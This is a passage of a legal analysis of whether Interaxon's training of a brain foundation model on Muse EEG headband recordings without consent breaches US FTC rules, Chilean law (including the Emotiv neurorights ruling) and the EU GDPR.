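Muse owners couldn't avoid training they didn't know about. Interaxon could argue that the training has large benefits, since a better model could improve sleep reports and perhaps help detect disease. But the company could have obtained many of those benefits with permission, so training without consent should be compared with training with consent.

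Injury is much harder to show. Interaxon removed the names before training, and no one has reported that a Muse owner lost money, was refused insurance or had a diagnosis exposed because of the training. Using a brain recording without permission is arguably an injury in itself, but the current FTC may not accept that. In 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the decision as a sign that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before using its unfairness power. A deception case therefore looks more promising, if something in the old policy was misleading.

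### Changing the policy after collecting the data

Interaxon revised its privacy policy after Science contacted it, but most of its archive dates from before the change. FTC staff addressed a very similar situation in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a post on the agency's technology blog. They warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using customers' data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its policy.

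The FTC staff relied on two earlier cases. In 2004, the agency charged Gateway Learning, which sold *Hooked on Phonics* reading products, after the company changed its policy to let it share customers' data without notifying them or getting their consent. In 2023, the FTC accused a genetic testing company of retroactively expanding the kinds of third parties that could receive people's data, also without notice or consent.

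For Muse owners, what this means depends on when Interaxon made and used a recording:

- Interaxon trained on the 50,000 hours before it revised the policy. The revision can't cure any deception in the old one.
- It hasn't used most of its older recordings for training, as far as press accounts show. If it wants to, the safest course is to contact those customers directly and get their consent.
- For people who see the new policy before making their first recording, the change isn't retroactive. They could still have a complaint if the company buried the disclosure.

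Interaxon could argue that the FTC's position doesn't apply to the older recordings, because the FTC staff were describing companies that break a commitment, and Interaxon's old policy made no commitment about AI. That defence is weaker if the policy told customers what the recordings were for.

The post isn't binding, and it dates from when Lina Khan chaired the agency. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts Warning of Threat AI Poses* reports that the FTC later removed other AI posts from that period. The FTC still listed this one in May 2026. The legal position doesn't depend on Khan, since the Gateway case came more than a decade before she took office.

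### Whether training counts as a health data breach

The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* also applies to health data outside HIPAA. It covers companies, including foreign ones, that keep personal health records for US citizens or residents. They must notify the people affected by a breach within 60 days of discovering it. Violations carry civil penalties (FTC, 2024), which makes the rule a stronger threat than Section 5.

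The Muse app probably keeps personal health records under the Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule's definition of health services includes internet-connected devices that track sleep, mental health or bodily functions, according to Compliancy Group's *Revised Health Breach Notification Rule*. The record must also have the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources, even if the customer never uses that capacity, as Rebecca Gwilt's *FTC Finalizes Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule* explains. An app that can combine headband readings with data from a phone would probably meet this condition, but one that can only display the headband's readings might not.

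Training is less likely to have been a breach. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand the Health Breach Notification Rule* notes that a breach now includes acquiring identifiable health information through an unauthorised disclosure as well as through a hack. Faegre Drinker (2024) discusses two cases in which the FTC had already used the rule against companies that disclosed customers' health information. If Interaxon had given identifiable recordings to an outside AI developer without permission, the rule would probably have required it to notify customers.

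But Interaxon trained the model itself, using recordings it already held. The FTC could argue that customers authorised the company to acquire their recordings only for sleep and meditation reports, so acquiring them for another purpose was unauthorised. This argument is difficult to make because the FTC's rule defines a breach only in terms of unauthorised acquisition, while HIPAA's definition also includes unauthorised use. The FTC's rule also covers only identifiable information, so Interaxon would have a further defence if it had properly de-identified the recordings before using them.

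### Orders to destroy AI models

The FTC has sometimes required a company to destroy an AI model as well as the data used to build it. It first did so in 2019 with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024).

The closest precedent for Interaxon is the FTC's case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's account in the Federal Register (2021), the app launched a feature in 2017 that used face recognition to sort photos by the people in them. Everalbum told users in a help article that the feature was off unless they enabled it. In most places it was on by default, and users there couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also told people who closed their accounts that it would delete their photos, but it kept them.

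Everalbum used images from customers' photos to develop face recognition on four occasions, and it put the technology from one of them into a product it sold to businesses. The FTC's two charges concerned the company's false statements about face recognition and deletion. The FTC didn't charge Everalbum with deception just for training on customers' photos without telling them, so the case doesn't establish that leaving training out of a privacy policy is illegal.

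The remedy nevertheless reached the models. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to destroy:

- the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, within 30 days;
- the face embeddings of users who hadn't expressly consented to them, within 90 days; and
- any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, also within 90 days.

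It had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. Before training face recognition on users' data again, it also had to tell users all the purposes for which it would use the data, separately from its privacy policy, and get their express consent.

In the Muse case, an order like this would cover embeddings as well as raw recordings. Because of the words "in part", it would probably also cover products built on the foundation model, such as a sleep-stage detector that Interaxon adapted from it.

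The main objection to such an order is its breadth. If Interaxon trained the model on recordings from several countries, an American order would destroy what the model had learned from all of them, including any the company had used lawfully. Supporters reply that a company shouldn't profit from data it obtained by deception. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum order because it made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Interaxon could also retrain the model on the recordings of customers who agreed.

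In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app for children as young as eight recorded users' food, activity and weight. According to the FTC, the companies collected children's information without proper parental consent, and the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13. The companies had to delete the unlawfully collected data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

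The FTC could demand money from WW because the case involved a federal children's privacy law that carries penalties. Everalbum paid nothing because its violations fell under Section 5. Interaxon would be in Everalbum's position unless it had broken the children's law or another rule with penalties. Its customers couldn't sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. WW and Everalbum both settled, so neither case tested whether a court would impose a model deletion order on a company that fought it.

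### Whether the FTC still seeks these orders

The FTC hasn't ruled out model deletion, but it seems much less willing to demand it than it was under Khan. Meador said in March 2026 that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", but that the FTC had not ruled out any option. Hughes and Whitford point out that neither the OkCupid settlement nor a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney required any data to be deleted.

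OkCupid was the FTC's first Section 5 privacy case under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson. The proposed order bans the company from misrepresenting its practices. Unlike many earlier privacy orders, it doesn't require a continuing compliance programme or a notice to the people affected, as Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes.

Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the data, and then told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had deleted any models trained on it. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The photos dated from 2014, and the company didn't say how long it had used the models. Public pressure can therefore lead to deletions that an order doesn't require, but in this case they came almost twelve years after the transfer.

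### What three senators asked the FTC to do

In April 2025, a month after Interaxon announced its foundation model, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey wrote to Ferguson about brain data. They argued that people who use a brain device for medical or cognitive support "should not later learn their brain signals trained an AI system". The letter, published by Senate Democrats, made six requests:

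1. Investigate whether neurotechnology companies are breaking Section 5.
2. Use the FTC's power to compel information to find out how these companies handle data and who else receives it.
3. Clarify how existing privacy standards apply to neural data.
4. Enforce the children's privacy law for children's brain data.
5. Begin writing a rule on neural data, with limits on secondary uses such as AI training.
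6. Apply basic transparency standards to every kind of neurotechnology, including wellness products, even when the data is de-identified.

The second and fifth requests, for compulsory reports and a rule, would have made the most difference to Muse owners. The reports could have revealed when companies trained their models and what customers had agreed to. The rule would have let the FTC seek penalties for a first violation. Chopra had identified its inability to do so as the main weakness in its privacy cases. The sixth request would have closed the de-identification gap, at least for disclosure. The senators asked for a reply within 30 days.

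### The MIND Act

The same senators introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or MIND Act, on 29 September 2025. It would order the FTC to study neural data but would not create new duties for headband makers.

The bill defines neural data as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system with neurotechnology. It adds a second category, "other related data", for measurements such as heart rate variability, eye movements and sleep patterns that someone could use to infer mental states or neurological conditions. This resembles the wider category that Magee and colleagues favour. The second category also makes it less important whether blood-oxygen readings from the Muse's fNIRS sensor count as neural data, because the bill would probably cover them either way.

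Within a year of the bill becoming law, the FTC would have to report on gaps in existing law and propose a framework for regulation. The bill suggests many possible recommendations, and several are directly relevant to the Muse case, including "separate, conspicuous consent mechanisms" for using neural data to develop computational models of the brain, limits on using data beyond clearly disclosed purposes, and a ban on some uses even when the user consents. The FTC would also examine what happens to brain data when a company merges, changes hands or goes bankrupt. The bill authorises $10 million for the work.

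The bill would place binding limits only on federal agencies. After the FTC's report, the White House science office would have 180 days to write guidance on how agencies may buy and use neurotechnology, and the budget office would have another 60 days to make it binding. A ban on violating that guidance would take effect a year later. If every office took all the time allowed, the ban would begin about two years and eight months after the bill passed.

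There are some advantages to having the FTC study companies' practices before Congress writes rules. The states have already produced conflicting definitions of neural data, and the FTC could compel companies to report those practices. But the training in the Muse case was done before the senators introduced the bill, and companies could train many more models before Congress acted on a report.

The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

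### Whether Congress could override state laws

The MIND Act has no clause overriding state law, so Colorado's consent rule and California's notice rule would remain in force if it passed. A general federal privacy law could override them. The two most prominent recent proposals for such a law, from 2022 and 2024, would have replaced many state privacy rules with a national standard, but neither passed.

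Businesses have a reasonable argument for a single federal standard, because a company that makes EEG headbands now has to apply different definitions and consent rules to customers in neighbouring states. A strong federal law could also protect people in states that have no privacy law. However, Congress could replace the stricter state rules with a weaker federal law, which would leave people in those states with less protection.

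Chopra used the Everalbum case to argue against overriding state laws. Everalbum had taken greater care with users in Illinois, Texas and Washington, which had laws on face recognition or biometric data, while deceiving users in states without such laws.

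## Chile's constitutional protection and the Emotiv judgment

Chile has the closest thing to a precedent for the Muse case. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, the American headset maker, to delete a customer's brain recordings. The court also rejected Emotiv's argument that it could use anonymised recordings for research without specific permission. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale*, an article by two lecturers at Lund University in Sweden, calls the decision the world's first ruling on commercial neural data.

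A Muse owner in Santiago could use much of the court's reasoning against Interaxon. But the decision binds only the parties to that case, the judges didn't consider AI training, and an order like the one against Emotiv would leave a trained model in place.

### The 2021 amendment

The first item in the list of basic rights in Article 19 of Chile's constitution protects life and physical and psychic integrity. In October 2021, *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial, 2021) added a paragraph to that item. The paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. It also requires legislation to set the conditions for using technology on people, and says the legislation must especially protect "brain activity, as well as the information coming from it".

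An EEG recording is information that comes from brain activity. But the paragraph doesn't define brain activity, mention consent or set a penalty, and it leaves all the detail to legislation. On a strict reading, it instructs Congress to legislate, and a headband owner couldn't rely on it until Congress had done so.

Five senators proposed the amendment on 7 October 2020, according to the official legislative history, Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024). One of them was Guido Girardi, a doctor who had worked on the subject with Columbia University neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, as ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights* recounts. The senators' motion already expressed concern about data, describing a world in which people voluntarily transfer it to systems they can't control.

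The amendment draws on the wider idea of neurorights, which are legal protections for the mind. López-Silva and Madrid, in *On the convenience of including neurorights in the Constitution*, list four things supporters want to protect: privacy, identity, agency (a person's control over their own decisions) and equity. Supporters fear that companies, hackers and foreign governments could use neurotechnology to exploit or manipulate people's minds. The Muse case mainly concerns privacy.

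*Neuroderecho analisis de la ley no 21383*, a University of Chile thesis, describes a companion bill, number 13.828, that dealt with neurorights in ordinary legislation. When the Supreme Court decided the Emotiv case in 2023, it cited no statute implementing the amendment.

### Girardi's complaint

Girardi himself brought the case. He bought an Insight, Emotiv's wireless EEG headset, through the company's website and received it at home on 21 March 2022. According to the Supreme Court's judgment (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023), he then accepted terms when he created an account in Emotiv's cloud and again when he connected the headset to the company's software.

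He chose the free licence instead of the paid "PRO" one, so he couldn't export his recordings. Emotiv still stored all of them in its cloud and had full use of them. According to Open Forum, the terms also gave Emotiv a worldwide, irrevocable and perpetual licence over the data.

Girardi filed a *recurso de protección*, a fast-track court action to protect constitutional rights. He said Emotiv's storage of his recordings exposed him to re-identification, hacking, surveillance, and the sale or reuse of the recordings without his permission. He also complained that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after customers closed their accounts, which he said violated his right to deletion under Law 19.628, Chile's 1999 data protection law.

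### Emotiv's defence

Emotiv accused Girardi of misusing the procedure and denied doing anything unlawful. It made four main arguments:

- Girardi had expressly consented to the processing of his personal and brain data when he set up the headset.
- He had listed hypothetical risks that apply to any online service, without showing how Emotiv had actually violated his rights.
- He could have withdrawn his consent or asked for deletion at any time. He had done neither, and hadn't answered the company's emails about it.
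- The recordings it kept for research were completely anonymised, encrypted and stored apart from customers' personal data. Law 19.628 treats data that nobody can associate with an identifiable person as statistical data, which falls outside the law.

The fourth argument resembles the one Interaxon could make about removing names and email addresses from Muse recordings.

The Santiago Court of Appeals heard the case first and asked government bodies for their views. The Public Health Institute and the health ministry replied that the Insight needed no health authorisation. The customs service replied that the device did need a customs certificate, and that the service had found none. The court ruled against Girardi on 24 May 2023. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on 9 August, discarding nineteen paragraphs of the lower court's reasoning.

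### Why anonymisation didn't help Emotiv

The Supreme Court held that Emotiv had not obtained the express consent it first needed to use its recordings in scientific research. The court didn't examine whether the recordings were really anonymous.

The judges took this requirement from Law 20.120, which governs scientific research on human beings. Under that law, participants must give prior, express, free and informed consent, knowing the purpose, benefits and risks of the research. They can withdraw at any time, and researchers must generally ask for consent again if the terms of the research change.

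The court then rejected the kind of consent Emotiv said it had, ruling that a customer who accepts a product's terms doesn't tacitly agree to research. The company needs specific consent that states the purpose of the research. More broadly, the judges said that nobody should put information obtained for one purpose to a different use unless the person concerned "knows and approves" it.

The Emotiv reasoning avoids the de-identification gap in Colorado's consent rule. If a Chilean court followed it, the company would have to ask the customer before the later use, even if it planned to de-identify the recordings thoroughly. The customer also wouldn't have to prove that someone could match a de-identified EEG recording to a person.

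But the court's reasoning has weaknesses that a company could exploit in a later case. Law 20.120 governs research "in a human being" and requires a consent form signed by the participant and by the directors of the research and of the centre where it takes place. These rules suit a clinical trial, and the judges didn't explain why they also apply to recordings that a customer made at home and a company later reused.

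The consent passage may not have decided the case. The court held that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy because it sold the Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. Emotiv could fairly reply that the health authority had told the lower court no authorisation was necessary. The missing customs certificate was a real defect, but it has little to do with mental privacy.

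### What the court ordered

The court ordered the Public Health Institute and the customs authority to evaluate the Insight so that its sale, its use and the handling of its data would comply with the law. It also ordered Emotiv to delete, without further formalities, all information in its cloud or portals connected with Girardi's use of the headset.

Girardi had asked for more. He wanted the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy for Chilean customers and stop selling the headset in Chile until it did. The judgment contains no such ban, although Open Forum reports one. The court left the decision about the headset to the two authorities.

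*La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) discusses the case as an example of judicial deference to expert agencies. It is an unusual example, because the court asked the health institute to look again at a product the institute had already said it didn't need to authorise. The judges explained that the technology raised problems the authorities hadn't studied. They set no deadline for the evaluation and no consequence if the authorities reached the same answer.

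The deletion order also put Emotiv in an awkward position, because Emotiv could find and delete Girardi's recordings among the research copies only if those copies weren't completely anonymous. The order doesn't mention algorithms or AI models, so it is much narrower than the FTC's order against Everalbum.

The ruling may not have changed how Emotiv treated its other customers. Press accounts don't report when Emotiv trained its Large Brain Model on headset owners' recordings, or whether it used any from Chile. If any of the training took place after August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court had already told Emotiv that accepting a product's terms is not consent to research.

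### How far the reasoning applies to Muse

The two cases are similar in most of the facts that mattered to the court.

| | Emotiv's Insight | Interaxon's Muse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's home | San Francisco | Toronto |
| Product | Consumer EEG headset, not sold as a medical device | Consumer EEG headband for sleep and meditation |
| Later use | Scientific and historical research | Training a brain foundation model |
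| What customers had agreed to | Terms accepted twice, which Emotiv said included express consent | A privacy policy that didn't mention AI training |
| Protection of identity | Anonymised and stored separately, according to Emotiv | Names and email addresses removed |
| Access to recordings | Export required a paid licence | Not part of the reported findings |

Muse owners have a stronger case on consent than Girardi did. Emotiv lost even though he had accepted its terms. Interaxon's policy did not mention training, so its customers had no terms on training to accept.

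Whether training a commercial AI model counts as scientific research is a harder question. Interaxon could call it product development, which would take it outside Law 20.120. A customer could cite the court's broader statement about using information for a different purpose, which isn't obviously limited to research. Interaxon staff have also published scientific work based on the company's archive, including the study by Banville and colleagues. The Emotiv reasoning fits that use of the recordings better than it fits training the foundation model.

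A Muse owner would have to bring a new case, because under Article 3 of Chile's Civil Code a judgment is binding only in the case it decides. Other judges may find the Emotiv reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. A person must generally file a protection action within 30 days of the act or of learning about it, so someone who read about Muse in early November 2026 had until early December.

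Enforcement would also be a problem. Emotiv defended itself in court, so the judges didn't have to deal with a foreign company that ignored them. If Interaxon refused to delete recordings held outside Chile, the customer would probably need help from a court where the company or its servers are. Chile's customs service can act on its own against headbands entering the country. That puts pressure on a company that wants to keep selling there, but it doesn't affect recordings the company already has.

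### The new data protection law

Chile passed a much stronger general privacy law in 2024. It was due to take effect in December 2026, but Congress voted in November to postpone it until 15 October 2027. According to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026), one reason for the delay is that the agency meant to enforce the law doesn't exist yet.

The government had asked for a longer delay, until 1 December 2027, and for changes to the penalty rules in the law's first year, according to the law firm Guerrero's *Nueva Ley de Protección de Datos* (2026). The Senate voted 33 to 6 for October 2027 (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027*, 2026). After the lower house approved the bill, El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described it as ready to become law. The bill provides for the agency's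 board to be appointed early, and the government hopes the board will publish guidance before the law takes effect. The postponement leaves companies' main obligations unchanged, according to an earlier Senate summary, *Protección de datos personales* (Senado de Chile, 2026).

The new law would apply to Interaxon if the company offers its products to people in Chile. It covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, with no minimum number of customers (Diario Oficial, *Ley Núm. 21.719*, 2024). These companies must also provide a working contact address for customers and the agency.

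Despite the constitutional instruction to protect brain information, the law's definition of sensitive data doesn't name neural data. A Muse recording would have to fit one of the existing categories, and each has a drawback:

- **Biometric data** must come from specific technical processing and "permit or confirm" someone's unique identification. This is wider than Colorado's test, because the company doesn't have to intend to identify anyone. But a raw recording may not count until software has turned it into something like an embedding, and the evidence that EEG can pick one person out of a large population is weak.
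- **Health data** is a natural description of a recording that a company uses to look for cognitive decline. It is a less natural description of a healthy person's meditation session.
- **Data on a person's biological profile** includes genetic, proteomic and metabolic data. These are only examples, so a regulator could add EEG, but it isn't very similar to any of them.

All three categories generally require express consent. For health and biological data, even a company with consent may use the data only for purposes set out in Chile's special health laws. Sleep tracking for personal interest may not be one of them, so a regulator that classed every Muse recording as health data could make the headband's ordinary service unlawful. That is a good reason for the agency to prefer another category, or for Congress to write a separate rule for neural data.

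If a recording is only ordinary personal data, Interaxon could try to train on it without consent by claiming a legitimate interest. It would still have to publish its purposes, and it couldn't use the data for a purpose it hadn't disclosed at collection unless the new purpose was compatible or another exception applied. The company must prove that its processing was lawful.

Adding a line about AI training to the terms of sale might not be enough either. The new law presumes that consent is not freely given if a company collects it as part of a contract that can be performed without the data. The law makes an exception for services that ask for nothing in return except consent to use data, but Muse owners also pay for their headbands.

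#### The research exception

A company can process sensitive health, biological or biometric data without consent for scientific research that serves the public interest or benefits human health. It can also do so to develop medical products that it couldn't develop otherwise. Interaxon could argue that a model for detecting early cognitive decline qualifies, but it would be harder to argue this for a model that improves a meditation app.

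This exception seems to conflict with the Emotiv judgment, which required specific consent for research. The two rules come from different statutes, so a court could apply both and require consent under Law 20.120 even where the data protection law doesn't. Interaxon would then be in the uncomfortable position of arguing that its training was scientific research under the data protection law but product development under Law 20.120.

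#### Anonymisation and penalties

The new law exempts anonymised data, as the old one did, but it defines anonymisation strictly. The process must be irreversible, and the company must have destroyed the link between the data and the person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, regulators must consider every means that could reasonably be used at the time of processing. As in Colorado, the law would still apply to recordings that Interaxon had only pseudonymised.

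Using data without a legal basis, or for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, is a serious infringement, and maliciously diverting data to a purpose the customer didn't agree to is a very serious one. *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), a leaflet from the national cybersecurity agency (ANCI), lists fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a monthly accounting unit. That is about 1.45 billion pesos, or US$1.45 million, at the rates in BioBioChile's *Ley de Protección de Datos vuelve a aplazar su entrada en vigencia* (2026).

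The law lets customers demand deletion of data that a company processed unlawfully, with an exception for research in the public interest. Withdrawing consent has no retroactive effect, so a customer can't undo training that the company did with valid permission. The law isn't yet in force, so it is unlikely to help anyone whose recordings were among the 50,000 hours, but it matters more for the rest of Interaxon's archive.

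### Whether Chile needed a separate right

Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák, in an editorial on the amendment, question whether Chile needed a constitutional reform. The Emotiv judgment provides some support for that view. The court found that Emotiv had violated the rights to psychic integrity and privacy, both of which the constitution protected before the amendment. The rule about consent came from an ordinary statute on research. The judges could probably have reached the same result without the amendment, and a modern data protection law would have given them a stronger legal basis than a statute designed for clinical research.

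Critics also consider the new right vague. Almost everything people do begins with brain activity, so the "information coming from it" could include speech, handwriting or exam answers. A narrower reading would limit the phrase to measurements of the nervous system, much like the definitions in American state laws. The court didn't have to choose between these readings because both cover EEG. It would have to choose in a case about a watch that infers mood from someone's pulse.

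Supporters reply that ordinary data protection law wasn't good enough. Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024), who analysed the ruling, doubt that either Chile's old law or the newer EU rules adequately protect neural data. Emotiv's anonymisation defence illustrates this, since the old law appeared not to cover the research recordings. The judges called the amendment "a direct mandate of protection", and it may have made them more willing to look beyond the old law for an answer. Supporters can also fairly say that most constitutional rights are broad. Privacy is hard to define too, and legislators and courts have worked out its limits over time.

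That reply depends on legislators passing the specific rules the amendment calls for. Three years after the amendment, Congress passed a long, detailed data protection law that left neural data out of its definition of sensitive data. Perhaps legislators thought the existing categories were sufficient, as the critics had argued, or perhaps they overlooked the amendment's instruction. Either way, the amendment didn't produce those rules.

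López-Silva and Madrid present a choice between the constitution and ordinary law, and an ordinary law would probably be more useful to Muse owners. If it required specific consent before a company trained AI on brain recordings, even anonymised ones, Interaxon would know exactly what it had to do. Under the constitutional paragraph, customers have to persuade a court in each case.

### UNESCO's recommendation

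Chile's approach has had some influence abroad, but there is still no binding international rule on neural data. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and transparency in the technology's use, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity.

Governments must submit a UNESCO recommendation to their competent authorities within a year of the conference that adopted it, but they don't have to turn it into law. The recommendation is not a treaty. It places no legal duty on Interaxon, and a Muse owner can't sue for a breach of it.

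UNESCO's 2025 recommendation could carry some weight in a Chilean court. In the Emotiv case, the judges cited two earlier UNESCO declarations, one on the use of scientific knowledge and one on bioethics, to support their view that neurotechnology must respect privacy and human dignity. The recommendation deals with neurotechnology directly, while neither declaration was written with consumer headsets in mind.

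## The European Union

The EU has no law specifically about brain recordings. It relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a general privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Most of the American neural data laws came too late to cover the model Interaxon announced in 2025, but the GDPR had already been in force for several years.

A Muse owner in Lyon probably has a stronger case than one in Denver or Los Angeles. Interaxon needed a legal ground for training on her recordings and had to tell her about the training, and European regulators can order a company to erase a model. The main doubts are whether a healthy person's EEG counts as health data, which is subject to stricter rules, and whether a regulator could enforce an order against Interaxon, which is in Toronto.

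### Whether the GDPR reaches Interaxon

The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. It has no revenue threshold or minimum number of customers, so a headband start-up too small for California's law would still have to comply. Prices in euros or delivery to EU addresses are good evidence that a company is targeting people in the EU, but a website they can merely open isn't enough.

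The law covers only processing related to those activities. Interaxon could argue that developing an AI model in Canada is separate from selling headbands in France, but this argument is weak because the recordings come from the headbands, which the company markets using its AI models.

If Interaxon has no office in the EU, it can't use the system under which one national regulator takes the lead. Each regulator could open its own case about customers in its own country.

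### Whether a recording is health or biometric data

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A recording stored under a customer's account easily qualifies. It is less clear whether the recording belongs to a sensitive category of data, which companies can't use unless a specific exception applies.

The GDPR doesn't list neural data among the special categories of data that get extra protection. TechEthos (2023), an EU-funded research project, asked policymakers to clarify the legal status of brain data under the regulation, but legislators haven't changed the list. A Muse EEG recording therefore has to count as biometric or health data to get the extra protection.

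Biometric data is the less promising category. Data is biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification, and it is sensitive only when a company uses it for that purpose. Training a foundation model doesn't identify anyone, so Interaxon could make the argument available to it in Colorado, and the EU wording supports that argument much more clearly.

Health data is information about someone's physical or mental health that reveals their health status. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets this broadly. In 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else. By that standard, a nightly record of someone's poor sleep probably qualifies. The argument is weaker for a recording of a healthy person meditating for ten minutes, although being healthy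 is also a health status.

In deciding whether an EEG recording is health data, a regulator would probably look at what the company does with it as well as what someone could find in it. A customer could argue that all EEG is health data because doctors can find signs of epilepsy or sleep disorders in it. But a doctor can also spot some illnesses in a photograph of a face, and few people think all photographs of faces are health data.

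Another rule helps customers whose recordings do contain signs of illness. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, restates it in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, the ban covers the whole set. A night of EEG meets this condition because the headband can't record someone's sleep without also recording any signs of a disorder. Interaxon could reply that it collects each customer's recordings separately, so one customer's epilepsy doesn't turn everyone's recordings into health data.

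### The legal grounds for training

Any use of personal data needs a ground from Article 6 of the GDPR. Health data also needs an exception from Article 9. These are the grounds that Interaxon could most plausibly claim for training its model:

| Ground | If the recording is ordinary personal data | If it is health data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Specific consent to training | The same, but explicit |
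| Contract with the customer | Only for what the service needs | Not enough |
| Legitimate interest | Possible, after a balancing test | Not enough |
| Scientific research | Not a ground by itself | Possible, if EU or national law provides for it |

Consent to the use of EEG recordings for a sleep report almost certainly doesn't cover using them to train AI. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and a company that wants data for several purposes should let people agree to each one separately. As in Colorado, accepting a policy that didn't mention training doesn't meet that standard.

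A vague clause about improving the product probably wouldn't have helped. *Mind Your Mind* (Lyreskog, Chneiweiss and colleagues, 2026), a guide for people who buy these devices, treats "to improve our services" and "for algorithm training" as warning signs when there is no separate opt-in. This advice matches the GDPR, though the guide itself has no legal force. The guide is less reliable where it suggests that wellness devices often fall outside the GDPR, which has no exemption for them.

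Interaxon couldn't rely on its contract with the customer either. The company has to run Alice's recording through a trained model to produce her sleep report, but it doesn't have to train the model on her recording, because a model trained only on volunteers' recordings could produce the report.

### Whether Interaxon could claim a legitimate interest

If the recordings are ordinary personal data, Interaxon's best option is to claim a legitimate interest, which doesn't require permission. The EDPB sets out a three-step test:

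1. The company's interest must be lawful, real and clearly described.
2. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim.
3. Customers' interests and rights must not override the company's interest.

Making a better sleep tracker is a real and lawful aim, so it easily meets the first step. The second step is harder to meet because Interaxon used only about 0.3% of its archive. If 1% of customers had agreed to training and had recorded as much as the average customer, the company would have had about 167,000 hours, more than three times what it used.

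The third step depends partly on what customers could reasonably expect, given the type of service and what the company told them. This favours Muse owners, as the similar test in Connecticut does.

Safeguards can improve a company's position. The Board gives the example of replacing names and email addresses in training data with fake ones, which is close to what Interaxon did. But it recommends this particularly where the content of the data is irrelevant to the training, as with many personal details in text for language models. Training on EEG recordings depends on the brainwaves themselves, which remain in the dataset after the names and email addresses are replaced.

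The Board also suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins. Interaxon can no longer do this for the 50,000 hours, but it could still do so for the rest of its archive.

### Notice, purpose and research

A company must tell people the purposes and legal ground when it collects their data, and must tell them about any new purpose before using the data for it. This duty applies to all personal data, so a Muse owner doesn't have to prove that EEG reveals anything about health. If neither the app nor the policy mentioned training, Interaxon probably broke this rule, and this is the simplest complaint its European customers could make.

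The GDPR's purpose limitation rule uses factors much like Connecticut's, and training a model to improve sleep reports would again be easier to defend than training one to look for cognitive decline.

The GDPR's research provisions could help Interaxon. They treat further use of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the company has suitable safeguards. The law's preamble includes technological development and privately funded work in its description of research, and Interaxon staff have published studies based on Muse recordings. But regulators generally expect research to follow the methods and ethical standards of its field, which is difficult to show for a model developed mainly to sell headbands.

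Even genuine research requires notice and a legal ground. For health data, the research exception must have a basis in EU or national law, and conditions differ between countries. Training could therefore be lawful research in one member state and unlawful in another.

### Fines and compensation

A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €20 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so it could exceed a small headband maker's entire annual revenue. Fines must be proportionate, so an actual fine would presumably be much lower.

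Customers can complain to their national regulator. Unlike customers in Colorado, they can also sue for compensation under the privacy law itself, including for distress. The Court of Justice has ruled that an infringement alone isn't enough, so they must show actual harm, but the harm doesn't have to be serious.

Collecting a fine from a company with no EU office may be difficult. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company that denies the GDPR applies to it. Interaxon has a stronger reason to cooperate than Clearview if it wants to keep selling headbands in Europe.

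### Data that one organisation can link to a person and another can't

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. To decide whether someone is identifiable, regulators consider every means of identification that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The preamble gives singling a person out as an example. This helps Muse headband owners argue that the GDPR protects their recordings, because the expert panel that rated brain data considered EEG more likely to single someone out than to reveal their name.

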